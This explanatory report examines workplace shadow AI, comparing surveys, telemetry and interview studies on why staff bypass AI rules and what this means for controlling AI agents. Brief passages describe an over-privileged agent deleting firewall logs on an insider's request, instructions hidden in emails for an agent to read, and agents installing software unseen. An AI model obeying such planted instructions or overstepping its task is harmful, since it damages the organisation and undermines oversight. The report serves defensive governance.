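# Why employees go around workplace AI rules, and what this means for controls on AI agents

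## What counts as going around AI rules, and how it is measured

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the permission the employer's rules require. Typical cases are an employee pasting a customer's letter into a personal chatbot account, or a programmer installing an AI assistant that the security team never reviewed. Employers respond with written rules, blocks, monitoring and their own AI tools. The risks have grown now that AI products can act on a user's computer as well as answer questions, because an unchecked tool can send emails and change files.

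### Shadow IT, shadow AI and workarounds

Shadow AI is a form of shadow IT, an older term for hardware, software or services that employees use for work without the IT department's approval. Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, include things that employees build themselves and approved software that they alter, so an Excel macro can qualify. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in its guidance *Shadow IT* (2023), instead applies the term to "unknown assets". An unapproved tool that the IT manager knows about but ignores, because enforcement isn't worth the effort, is shadow IT under the first definition but not the second. Approval is the better test for a study of rule-breaking, since people can break a rule openly. Both definitions exclude a personal phone used for work under a bring-your-own-device policy, because the employer has agreed to it.

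AI adds two cases that are hard to classify. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* describes shadow AI as use outside an official policy or approved approach, which includes use by staff whose employer has no AI policy. These staff have no rule to go around, so a survey that counts them partly measures the absence of rules. The second case is unapproved use of an approved tool. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers at 27 Australian operators of water, energy and communications services. Some described staff who applied approved AI to data they were entitled to see, in ways nobody had assessed. One such analysis could reveal a colleague's pay without breaching any access control. Suppliers also switched on AI features in software that the organisation had already cleared.

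A workaround is a way of doing a task that avoids a control, and a control is any measure that limits or records what staff do with AI. Workarounds only partly overlap with shadow IT. In Haag and Eckhardt's examples, an employee who goes back to paper because the official system is a nuisance is using a workaround but not shadow IT. Another employee joins a WhatsApp group because all their colleagues are in it, which is shadow IT even though they may have met no obstacle.

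### From a pasted question to an agent

A clerk who handles suppliers' invoices might paste a supplier's complaint into a personal chatbot account and ask for a polite reply. Some text has left the company, but the clerk still reads, edits and sends the draft. A week later, the clerk might upload the whole payment spreadsheet so that the chatbot can find the disputed invoice. More data leaves this time, but the clerk still makes any changes in the company's own systems.

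Then the clerk installs an AI agent on the work laptop, connects it to the mailbox and the accounts folder, and tells it to deal with supplier complaints. An AI agent is software in which a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. The agent reads a message, passes it to the model, opens the file the model selects, passes back the contents, and continues until it has sent a reply. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar three-part definition (a model, a loop and tools) because it covers a home-made script of a few dozen lines as well as a commercial product.

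The agent runs with the clerk's permissions, so it can open whatever the clerk can, including folders that have nothing to do with suppliers. The mail server records its messages as the clerk's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber agencies, treats the risk an agent can introduce as directly determined by its privileges. In one of its scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An outsider can try something similar by hiding instructions in an email that the agent will read. The guidance was written for agents that an organisation deploys on purpose, whereas nobody has reviewed the clerk's agent.

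### Where each control acts

Employers have several kinds of control to choose from, and these touch the clerk's work at different points.

| Control | Where in the work it acts | What the clerk meets |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Before the work, if the employee remembers it | A policy against putting supplier data in personal accounts |
| Approved-tool list | At the choice of a tool | A page that names the permitted assistants |
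| Supplying a tool | At the choice of a tool | A company assistant, ready to open |
| Approval step | Between the choice and the first use | A request form and a wait |
| Network block | At the moment of connection | A chatbot page that does not load |
| Per-action prompt | During the work, before an action | A question: may the agent send this email? |
| Monitoring | During the work or afterwards, without stopping it | Nothing, or a later call from the security team |

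Rules, lists and request forms work only if people consult them. A network block works without people's cooperation, but only for services on the blocklist. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (2026) quotes David Chismon of the NCSC as saying that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Of the controls in the table, only the per-action prompt can stop an agent between steps. Those listed above it act only before the agent starts.

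Employers usually combine these measures. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of employers that show a warning screen before a chatbot opens, switch off a product's agent features but leave the rest available, or grant formal exceptions in which a named person accepts the risk. Several organisations preferred monitoring to blocking because they wanted to see the demand and talk to the people behind it. Some restricted public tools only after supplying one of their own.

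Friction is the time, effort, delay and interruption that a control imposes on the person who obeys it. Its forms are hard to compare. A five-second prompt that appears sixty times a day takes up five minutes and interrupts the clerk sixty times. An approval step may take five minutes of form-filling and then three weeks of waiting, during which the supplier's complaint sits unanswered. Both require about the same effort from the clerk, but only the wait makes it impossible to finish the task on time. *Managing unsanctioned IT*, from New Zealand's NCSC, gives this kind of delay as a reason why staff find their own solutions.

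Displacement happens when activity moves from a place that a control covers to one that it does not. If the employer blocks the chatbot on the laptop, the clerk can photograph the screen with a phone and ask there. Haag and Eckhardt expected a vicious circle in which staff adopt a tool because official IT obstructs them, the employer adds another obstacle by blocking the tool, and staff carry on in secret. They left this hypothesis for others to test. Managers in the Australian interviews believed much the same, and one said that after a ban "we can't see it at all". Their opinion is informed, but by their own account they would be unable to observe the displacement they predicted.

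### Four people behind the same upload

A log entry shows that someone sent a supplier list to an outside chatbot. At least four sorts of employee could have produced it.

One employee did not know the rule, or did not know that a supplier list was sensitive. Habit contributes to this, and the NCSC, in a document quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* (2026), acknowledges that staying with the AI service one uses at home "may feel natural". Another employee knew the rule but had a deadline. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) divides the reasons for breaking security rules into lack of awareness, compliance that is too burdensome, and compliance that is impossible. The last two both apply to the employee with the deadline, but they need different fixes. A slow approved tool calls for a faster one, whereas a tool that cannot open scanned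 invoices leaves the employee no compliant way to do the job.

A third employee means harm and is taking the list to a competitor. *VISTA* (Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues, 2023) classifies threats from inside an organisation. It argues that insiders differ in what they know, how motivated they are to comply, and what they intend, so a remedy that works on one will fail on another. Training helps someone who doesn't know the rule, but it does not deter a thief, who may even learn from it where the monitoring is.

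The remaining employee cares about security, thinks the official procedure is unworkable, and has built a private alternative that seems safe. Kirlappos and colleagues call this shadow security. Our clerk might remove the suppliers' names from the list before uploading it, or run a small model on the laptop instead so that no invoice leaves the building. Either could be a sensible precaution, but it could also fail in ways the clerk has no training to notice, and the security team cannot check it because they do not know it exists.

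Secrecy is a poor guide to which of the four an employer is dealing with, because people also hide harmless tools when they fear punishment. Canale and Soulis treat the "evader", who renames a program or runs it inside a virtual machine to escape detection, as a separate type of user. They also add the agent itself as an actor that is not an employee and can install further software without its user's knowledge.

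### Three ways to count, and how each one errs

Ways to measure unapproved use include asking people, reading network records and scanning computers. The last two produce telemetry, meaning automatic records of what software and networks do.

Asking employees is the only method of the three that can cover AI use on personal phones and learn motives directly. On the whole, it underestimates how often employees break the rules. The NCSC warns that if an employer punishes one person, that person's peers will keep quiet about their own practices, and the Australian Government adds that some staff hide AI use because they do not want to look lazy or seem to be cheating. Employees also cannot report breaking a rule they have never read. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), a study of educational institutes, cites earlier corporate research that found limited awareness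 of company policy. The wording of a question can also inflate the figure. "Have you ever used" counts people who tried a tool once two years ago, and a question about tools "not provided by your employer" also counts tools that the employer permits.

Another problem with asking managers is that they can report only what has reached them. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues held interviews between December 2025 and April 2026, and their interviewees said they had seen no unapproved agents. But one interviewee also mentioned staff who had been building their own document-search systems on top of AI models, which the organisation discovered only when the builders wanted to share them. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that there were no unapproved agents.

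Network records do not depend on employees being honest about what they use. A company's web gateway logs which services its computers contact and matches them against a catalogue of known applications. The count can be too low because the gateway misses personal phones on mobile data, laptops at home (unless they carry the company's own proxy software), services absent from the catalogue, and models that run entirely on the laptop. Other errors push the count up. Canale and Soulis point out that the gateway cannot tell an approved program from an unapproved script when both call the same AI provider. Unless the employer's equipment can read the login, it also cannot tell a managed account (one the employer provides and can oversee) from a personal one. A clerk who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe counts as a user too. Alert totals, meanwhile, do not show how many people are involved. One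 of the Australian organisations reported more than 1,300 data-loss alerts in a month, which could have come from a thousand people or from a dozen.

Scans check the computer itself. An ordinary software inventory lists installed products, so it includes an agent that someone tried once and forgot but misses a script that needed no installation. Canale and Soulis compared the traces left by a commercial coding agent and by a short Python script that behaved the same way. The product left all six kinds of evidence they looked for, including program files, settings and history. The script left only two, a network connection and a command window, and only while it was running. Searching for suspicious behaviour instead flags harmless software, because routine developer tools also connect to the internet and run commands. Scans of company machines cannot detect agents on personal devices or agents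 that run entirely in a provider's cloud.

A scan's estimate of AI use depends on which tools its operator counts. Canale and Soulis distinguish tools that are active now, were used recently, are only installed, or have been removed but have left traces. Counting all installed tools overstates use. Counting only active ones understates it, because an agent that runs for ten seconds will usually start and finish between scans.

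The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical firm with 200 employees shows. In the past month, 80 of them (40%) used AI in ways that broke the firm's rules: 40 used a chatbot website on their work laptops, 24 used AI only on their own phones, and 16 used agents on their laptops.

| Method | Real cases it catches | Cases it wrongly adds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking all staff | 56; the other 24 stay silent or do not know the rule | 0 | 28% |
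| Network records | 50: all 40 website users and 10 of the 16 agent users | 20 who opened a chatbot for private matters | 35% |
| Scanning for installed agents | 12; the other 4 agents are home-made scripts | 8 with an agent they never use | 10% |

The network figure is closest to the true figure, but only because its 20 false cases happen to offset most of its 30 misses. The same survey answers can also give two different rates. If 112 employees say they use AI at work, the 56 who admit to breaking the rules are 28% of the staff and 50% of the AI users, and either percentage could appear in a headline.

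Suppose the firm now blocks the chatbot websites. Of the 40 people who used them, 10 stop and 30 move to their phones. True use falls from 80 people to 70, or from 40% to 35%. Use recorded on the network falls from 35% to 5%, because the records now show only the 10 agent users. An employer who relied on those records would think the block had worked far better than it did.

### The questions that the evidence has to answer

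Telemetry can show that an employee visited an outside chatbot, but not why. To explain why staff bypass the tools their employer has approved, researchers have to rely on surveys and interviews, in which people leave some things out.

Testing how well a control's friction predicts that people will bypass it requires a measure of the friction and a separate measure of what the same people then do. Complaints about friction are easy to collect, but without separate measures, a tired employee's annoyance may be mistaken for evidence of both.

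An agent control plane is a central system that registers an organisation's agents, gives them identities and permissions, and logs or blocks their actions. It might reduce the number of unapproved agents by leading employees to register them, or increase it if its requirements lead employees to run agents on machines it does not cover. Its register alone cannot show which has happened, because an agent that nobody registered may never appear there.

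## What office workers say about using unapproved AI

### The main surveys

The largest survey of AI use at work is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). A University of Melbourne team ran it independently, with some funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Around the end of 2024, the team questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). They asked respondents who used AI at work how often they had done so "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines", and 44% gave an answer other than "never". There seems to be no newer edition, and Redelinghuys was still quoting this one in September 2026, in *Why your employees are lying about using AI*. The survey's list of tools ranged from chatbots to factory robots but did not include agents, so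 the answers mostly concern pasting things into a chatbot.

The share who broke the rules depends on who is counted and how often they did so. Because 27% of the employees surveyed never use AI at work, the 44% of users who broke the rules are about 32% of all employees. That includes people who did so only "rarely". Those who did so at least sometimes are 31% of users, or roughly 23% of all employees. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) presents the 44% as a share "of employees" and as a measure of shadow AI, but it is a share of AI users, and the question also covered misuse of approved tools.

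Four companies have since published surveys, and all four sell related products or services. BlackFog (2026) sells software that stops data from leaving a company, Lenovo sells computers and workplace IT services, and LexisNexis (2026) sells AI research tools to lawyers and other professionals. PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, hired the polling firm Wakefield Research, and *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents the results.

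| Survey | Date and sample | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Around the end of 2024; over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | Ever used AI against policies or guidelines | 44% of AI users |
| BlackFog | November 2025; 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at firms with more than 500 staff | Uses AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Lenovo | December 2025 and January 2026; 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with 1,000 staff or more | Uses AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | 20% to 33% |
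| LexisNexis | Published in 2026; 1,400 professionals | Uses generative AI without formal approval | 53% |
| Janke, for PagerDuty | April 2026; 1,250 office professionals outside IT, in four countries, at companies with revenue of $500 million or more | Has used AI at work while believing that company policy barred it | 66% |

TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* reports a still higher figure from the PagerDuty survey, in which 88% had shared work-related information with public AI tools.

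Much of this spread comes from differences in definition. PagerDuty's 66% includes anyone who lapsed even once. LexisNexis's 53% counts use without formal approval, which doesn't necessarily break a rule. In that survey, 28% said their organisation had no policy on generative AI and another 42% were not sure, so at most 30% knew of one. If the same people answered every question, at least 23% of the sample (53 minus 30) used AI without approval and without knowing of any policy on it.

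The populations also differ. PagerDuty's rate rises to 72% at companies with 1,500 or more employees. Janke describes the 66% in one place as a share of office professionals and in another as a share of workers who have used AI, and these two groups may differ in size.

The sponsors' interests show most clearly in the headlines. MSP Channel ran a Lenovo announcement under the title *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*. In the announcement, 70% is the share of employees who use AI every week, and the share working beyond IT oversight is "up to one third". TechRadar wrote that PagerDuty's respondents "knew" they were breaking policy, but the survey had asked what they believed.

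The Melbourne and Lenovo surveys agree fairly well when both are expressed as shares of all employees. Melbourne's results imply that 23% to 32% break AI rules, depending on whether people who rarely do so are counted, and Lenovo's that 20% to 33% use AI outside IT's control. A quarter to a third of employees is therefore a reasonable estimate for an ordinary large employer, though probably a low one, because people under-report. BlackFog's 49% is also a share of all respondents, but 86% of its sample used AI at least weekly, compared with about 70% of Lenovo's.

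### The reasons workers give

The surveys mostly asked people whether they agreed with a justification or faced a certain obstacle. None of the figures below directly measures why people used a particular tool.

| Reason | Share | What the respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| No approved tool | 22% | Their employer provides no AI tools (Lenovo) |
| | 63% | Going without IT oversight is acceptable if there is no approved option (BlackFog) |
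| A worse approved tool | 23% | They doubt that the employer's AI tools always give reliable information (Lenovo) |
| Deadlines | 60% | Unsanctioned tools are worth the security risk if they help people work faster or meet deadlines (BlackFog) |
| Unclear rules | 56% | They have used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed (Gillespie and colleagues) |
| Tolerant managers | 21% | The employer would "turn a blind eye" if the work is on time (BlackFog) |
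| Knowing better than IT | 72% | They understand AI for their job better than the team that manages it (Janke) |

The lack of an employer-provided tool can explain only part of unapproved AI use. Lenovo's 22%, which Human Resources Director reports in *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, is a minority of AI users. The Melbourne figures suggest that some people who have employer tools also use others. Among AI users, 42% had tools from their employer and 70% used free public ones, so at least 12% were in both groups. In BlackFog's survey, 34% used the free version of a product whose company version their employer had approved. These employees did not object to the product itself, and may simply have used an account they already had.

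The numerical evidence that approved tools are worse is weaker. Lenovo's 23% reflects a high bar, since nobody should expect an AI tool to be right every time, and people might doubt ChatGPT just as much. Fortune (2025) gives a fuller account, drawing on interviews and other research by MIT's Project NANDA. It reports that staff liked consumer tools because they could adapt them to their own work at once, whereas company systems came with approval cycles and integration problems. This suggests that staff prefer consumer tools partly because of the process around approved ones, which a better model would not fix.

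Many workers are unsure of the rules. In a survey that Fortune (2026) covered, 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved. But the 66% in PagerDuty's survey thought they were breaking policy, so confusion does not explain their behavior. A clearer policy would help only the workers who do not know the rules.

Managers send mixed signals about enforcement. Fortune reports that 78% of executives want to discipline people for shadow AI, yet 62% of those executives say its risk is overstated compared with the risk of not using AI at all. Only 21% of workers recalled a warning about AI policy. PagerDuty's respondents had met more resistance. Of those who had used AI outside the rules, 53% had received informal feedback and 48% had faced formal consequences such as a warning. If 66% of the sample had broken the rules, about 32% of all respondents had faced formal consequences.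 The two surveys asked different questions of different workforces, but neither suggests that all employers ignore unapproved AI use.

An obvious source of workers' confidence is their experience with AI outside work. Among PagerDuty's respondents who use AI for their job, 89% first used it outside work. They bring habits and a favourite tool with them, and they may be right that they know its uses in their own job better than a central team does. But that doesn't mean they know where the tool sends a customer's data, and the survey question did not separate these two kinds of knowledge.

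### Leaders and frontline staff

Senior people are more likely to put speed first. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and C-level executives and 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents thought that speed trumps privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff and 38% of junior executives. Senior people were also somewhat more confident about their own grasp of AI in PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), where 77% of senior leaders and 66% of mid-level managers and below believed that they understand AI for their job better than the technology team does.

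These findings are about attitudes, and an executive may have the authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf when an administrator does not. Evidence on conduct is weaker. Gillespie and colleagues found that high earners were more likely than others to break AI policies, even after accounting for how often they used AI. But income explained only about 3% of the variation, and it is an imperfect measure of rank.

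*Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) gives the same figures as BlackFog, 69% of senior leaders and 37% of staff, but attributes them to the monitoring company Teramind. Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, not a sample of frontline staff, so it most likely reused BlackFog's result. The finding therefore probably still rests on one survey.

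In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company applies its AI rules differently to leaders. Even among senior leaders, the figure was 78%. An employee who sees a director paste a contract into a chatbot may conclude that the rule doesn't apply equally to everyone, whatever the written policy says.

### Why people hide AI they are allowed to use

An employee can hide legitimate use of the company's own assistant. Gillespie and colleagues asked about hiding and rule-breaking separately, and found that 61% of AI users had avoided revealing that they used it in their work, while 44% had broken a policy. In PagerDuty's survey, 33% would hide their use to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% cited restrictive policies or fear of what their peers would think. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) links hiding AI use to fear of losing one's job.

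Experiments suggest that the fear of judgement is partly justified. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, each described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected colleagues to find them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to disclose that they used it. In the second, 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the employee who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than one who had a colleague's help or none, whatever the employee's age, sex or job.

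In the third experiment, participants acting as hiring managers chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, and their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer candidates who did. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI.

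Engineers also judge each other this way. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the HKU Centre for AI, Management and Organization, describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Reviewers who thought AI had helped rated the code's author 9% lower on competence on average. The drop was larger for women and older workers.

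People who disclosed their AI use lost trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which the University of Arizona describes in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. A summary by the software vendor Datbot puts the fall at 18% among investors judging an advertiser and 20% among clients of graphic designers. Schilke and Reimann, who ran the experiments, found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and fell further when a third party exposed the use. This gives employees a reason to hide their AI use when they think exposure is unlikely. If disclosure harms a person's reputation by an amount *d* and exposure harms it by a larger amount *e*, someone who cares only about reputation will keep quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*. For example, if exposure does twice as much harm as disclosure, that person will keep quiet unless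 discovery is more likely than not.

The closest test of what happens with an approved tool is a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort images using AI recommendations that the employer supplied. A personnel specialist would review their results, and the best could win another job at double the pay. All the freelancers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI. The specialist saw only the accuracy of some freelancers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

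Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest, a relative fall of 14%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They gave up correct answers, and possibly better-paid work, to avoid looking dependent. Telling them that the specialist already knew of their strong track record made no difference. Almog later had returning workers rate one another. These workers penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on the accuracy of the colleague they ended up with.

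Even a perfect approved tool would therefore leave this motive in place, because the stigma attaches to any use of AI. The tool could even strengthen the motive, because the employer can see into a managed account, which makes it safer for the company but more exposing for the employee. Almog's freelancers reacted by using the AI less. An office worker might instead switch to a personal account on a phone, but the experiment did not test this.

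The size of the effect in real offices is uncertain. Reif's participants judged strangers from short descriptions, and a colleague with years of good work may be judged less harshly. The effect also depends on the task. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, from the University of Kent, reports much less criticism of using AI for coding or scheduling than for personal messages. *Inspired or entitled?*, a 2026 study of coworkers' reactions, adds that people infer less about a person from their AI use as more people adopt it. The motive is probably strongest where managers do not use AI, and it may weaken as they start to.

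### From stated reasons to causes

Survey answers are reasonable evidence of what people know and what they find easy to defend, but much weaker evidence of what would change their behaviour. They also show that people use unapproved AI for more than one reason, so no single fix is likely to be enough.

Employees can come up with a justification after they break a rule. BlackFog found that 60% of employees consider unsanctioned tools worth the risk when they save time, and that 49% use such tools. Based on those totals alone, anywhere from 18% to 100% of the people using unapproved tools could hold that view. Even if all of them did, that would not prove that deadlines drove them, because someone who started out of habit could also agree that the time saved is worth the risk. To treat time pressure as a cause, a researcher would need to compare equally busy people who did and did not break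 the rule.

Shame also distorts the answers. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. According to the University of Chicago, about 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Part of the gap may come from students overestimating their peers' use, but in a second survey, students mostly attributed it to shame and worry about seeming incompetent. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agrees that the bias might reverse in workplaces where the boss wants everyone to use AI. Employees who have no good reason for using unapproved AI, or an embarrassing one, can choose a more acceptable answer, such as "to meet a deadline".

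In the Melbourne study's most quoted comparison, 67% of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI said they had uploaded sensitive files to public AI tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Only 6% of employees reported a ban. Gillespie and colleagues took the comparison as a sign that bans may be ineffective. But employers may have imposed bans because staff were already uploading sensitive files, or because the organisation holds more of them. Employees under a ban may also be quicker to recognise an upload as sensitive. Separating these explanations takes evidence beyond survey answers, such as network logs or a diary study, in which the same person reports repeatedly over several days.

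## A multinational whose staff built their own security: 118 interviews

Kirlappos and colleagues at University College London analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational energy company. Unlike a tick-box survey, an interview lets a researcher ask what was happening when an employee broke a rule. The interviews predate workplace chatbots and concern passwords, memory sticks and file sharing, but the staff faced much the same controls that employers now put around AI, including slow approvals, blocks, and official tools that were worse than the unofficial ones.

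### How the researchers gathered the accounts

The team recruited participants through the company's email newsletter. The chief information security officer encouraged staff to take part and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. The first 120 people to reply got an interview appointment, and participants received the equivalent of $40. They worked in the US or the UK, in departments such as customer service, finance and network maintenance, and none ranked above lower-to-middle management.

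Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. The interviewers asked what people knew of the company's security policies and how they had found them in practice, but did not press anyone to admit to breaking them. The three authors labelled the passages in ten interviews and agreed on a set of labels, which one of them then applied to all 118. This method, grounded theory, draws categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

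All 118 interviewees showed they knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. Fifteen were careful even though they knew of no rule about it. Twenty said colleagues kept them in line, including one whose teammate turned the display upside down on any computer left unlocked.

These answers count against the idea that rule-breakers don't care, although people who volunteer to discuss security may care more than most. The figure of 118 also needs qualifying, because in Kirlappos's doctoral thesis (2016), which reanalyses the same interviews, 75 people said the information they personally handled was not sensitive. Someone can believe that the company's data needs protecting and still think the rules are about other people's files.

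### What it cost to follow the rules

For 47 interviewees, doing a task the approved way took longer. Access rights were a common cause. One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems the job required, using other people's logins in the meantime, and got it shortly before leaving. Others kept copies of files on their laptops because the connection to the company network was too slow to work over.

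Security measures stopped work altogether for 53 people, for example when the email filter rejected documents they were waiting for. The measures also took mental effort, and 37 people wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used because they had too many to remember. Twenty-eight people described systems that could not adapt when circumstances changed. One employee, who was off work for a month, let a colleague into their mailbox because nobody else could follow up some unresolved work.

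The counts are less exact than they look. The thesis gives much higher figures for some of the same behaviour.

| What interviewees reported | Kirlappos and colleagues, 2014 | Kirlappos's thesis, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 | 88 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 | 61 |
| They wrote passwords down | 37 | 45 |
| Their reports of problems went unanswered | 8 | 8 |

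The people and interviews were the same, so the differences must come from how the researchers coded the answers. According to the thesis, even its own figures are probably too low, because the average interview covered only about 20 of the 47 topics. A person missing from a count may never have discussed the subject. The study is good evidence that these burdens existed and of how people dealt with them, but poor evidence of how common each one was.

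### Substitutes that staff believed were safe

Earlier research had treated compliance as a yes-or-no decision. Kirlappos and colleagues found that many employees did something in between, called shadow security, in which they replaced an unworkable rule with their own substitute. Unlike an ordinary workaround, shadow security is still an attempt to protect something.

One interviewee needed to move a file but had no encrypted memory stick, which would have kept anyone who found it from reading the file. The employee used an ordinary stick and deleted the file afterwards for security. This gave little protection, because deleted files can usually be recovered and anyone who later found the stick might still have read the file.

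Another employee sometimes lent a login to a trusted colleague, then changed the password as soon as possible. This works better because it limits how long the colleague has access, but the company's records would still show the colleague's actions as the employee's own. A third kept a written list of passwords in a locked desk drawer, usually with the laptop, and admitted that this was "probably not too clever".

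Some practices in the study don't fit the definition. A colleague taught one interviewee to get documents past the email filter by asking the sender to change the file extension, so the filter would treat them as another file type. This bypasses the filter without adding another safeguard. Kirlappos and colleagues count 43 people who used unofficial practices when security blocked their work, but do not separate those who added a safeguard from those who only got around the block. The thesis reports that 104 of the 118 had devised their own security practices. Some of those practices arose because the employee thought the policy was unnecessary, not because it was unworkable.

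Staff who have built their own substitute for an official control have shown that they will put some effort into security, and roughly how much. Kirlappos and colleagues therefore recommend that employers use these substitutes to design official controls that fit the work, instead of trying to stamp them out. They do not recommend simply ignoring the substitutes, because staff can protect the company only against the risks they understand.

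### Three causes behind the same memory stick

The team's three causes of rule-breaking (not knowing the rule, finding it too burdensome and being unable to follow it) come from an earlier analysis of interviews at the same company. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) report in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* that 53% of employees had used their own unencrypted USB sticks to share data they considered sensitive. Any of the three causes could lead an employee to do this.

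| Cause | What employees said about memory sticks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Deleting the files afterwards makes an ordinary stick safe | An explanation of how people recover deleted files |
| High cost | The encrypted stick is slower and more trouble | A faster encrypted stick |
| Impossibility | The company's stick is too small for the files, or the employee has none | Bigger sticks, and enough of them |

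Several causes can also apply to the same person. The employee who deleted the file had no encrypted stick, found the ordinary one "quicker, easier" than following the policy, and seems to have thought that deleting the file would remove most of the risk. Training alone would not have given this employee a compliant way to move the file.

The researchers followed the interviews with a survey that drew 1,256 responses. In one scenario, a team with a deadline needs restricted files that some members lack permission to open, and fixing the permissions takes about a week. The most popular choice, picked by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to the team's mailing list, even though the people who chose it rated it the second most risky option. In written comments, most respondents described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the harm from breaking the rule as only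 possible.

However, all four options in the scenario broke the rules, so the survey can show which violation people prefer under pressure but not how many would have waited the week.

### Managers who set their own rules

Much of the company's security depended on team managers. Twenty-nine interviewees said their managers decided who could see which data, and 57 had worked out with their manager or colleagues what the security rules meant. Yet the three managers among the interviewees said they had received no security training. One knew of no company guidance on handling financial data and relied on personal judgment.

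The rule an employee learned could depend on the team. Some managers considered it normal for newcomers to borrow a login until their own access came through. A newcomer who did so was following the manager's instructions but breaking company policy. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse call companies complicit in such cases, because they reward staff for output and rarely carry out the punishments they threaten. They mention another company that declared any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal, although enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month.

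Some employees had first tried reporting problems officially. One had reported that a contractor received a laptop still holding a director's files, and had also raised problems with memory sticks, but said of such reports that "you never get anywhere". Eight people said that their concerns went unnoticed, and 13 saw no attempt to improve security. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that employees generally felt the company did not listen, but eight people are weak support for that conclusion, even allowing for interviews in which the subject never came up.

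Later research suggests why such reports might not lead to changes. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) found that nobody in the organisations it covered felt responsible for the burden that security placed on employees. These organisations usually told staff whom to contact if they had trouble, instead of making the tools easier to use.

### The compliance budget

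After interviewing 17 employees of two large companies, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed an explanation in *The Compliance Budget* for why people who care about security follow one rule and break another. They argue that people weigh the burden each security demand places on them against its benefits to themselves and the company. The burden adds up across demands, and the researchers expect compliance to fall once the total passes a person's limit.

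A bare version of the idea fits in one line. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs of the separate controls as the employee feels them, and *L* is the employee's limit, then the employee follows all the controls as long as

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *L*.

In an invented example, a worker tolerates 20 minutes of security work a week and already spends 14 on logins, prompts and encrypted files. The company then requires a weekly 10-minute approval form for the worker's AI agent, which raises the total to 24 minutes, 4 over the limit. If the company drops an old control that takes 5 minutes, the total falls to 19 and the worker can follow all the remaining controls.

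The company solved the problem without changing the form. A 10-minute form would have caused no trouble for a worker who was spending only 8 minutes on security. Under the compliance budget, whether staff put up with a new control depends partly on how tedious it is and partly on other, unrelated controls. The team that designs the agent form may not know about those other controls.

The idea does not predict which control the worker will drop at 24 minutes. The worker might skip the form, or might fill it in and stop encrypting files, which would make the new rule appear to be working. The limit can also change. Kirlappos's thesis suggests that people will tolerate less when a deadline is close. If the worker's tolerance fell to 15 minutes in a busy week, the improved total of 19 would again be 4 minutes over the limit.

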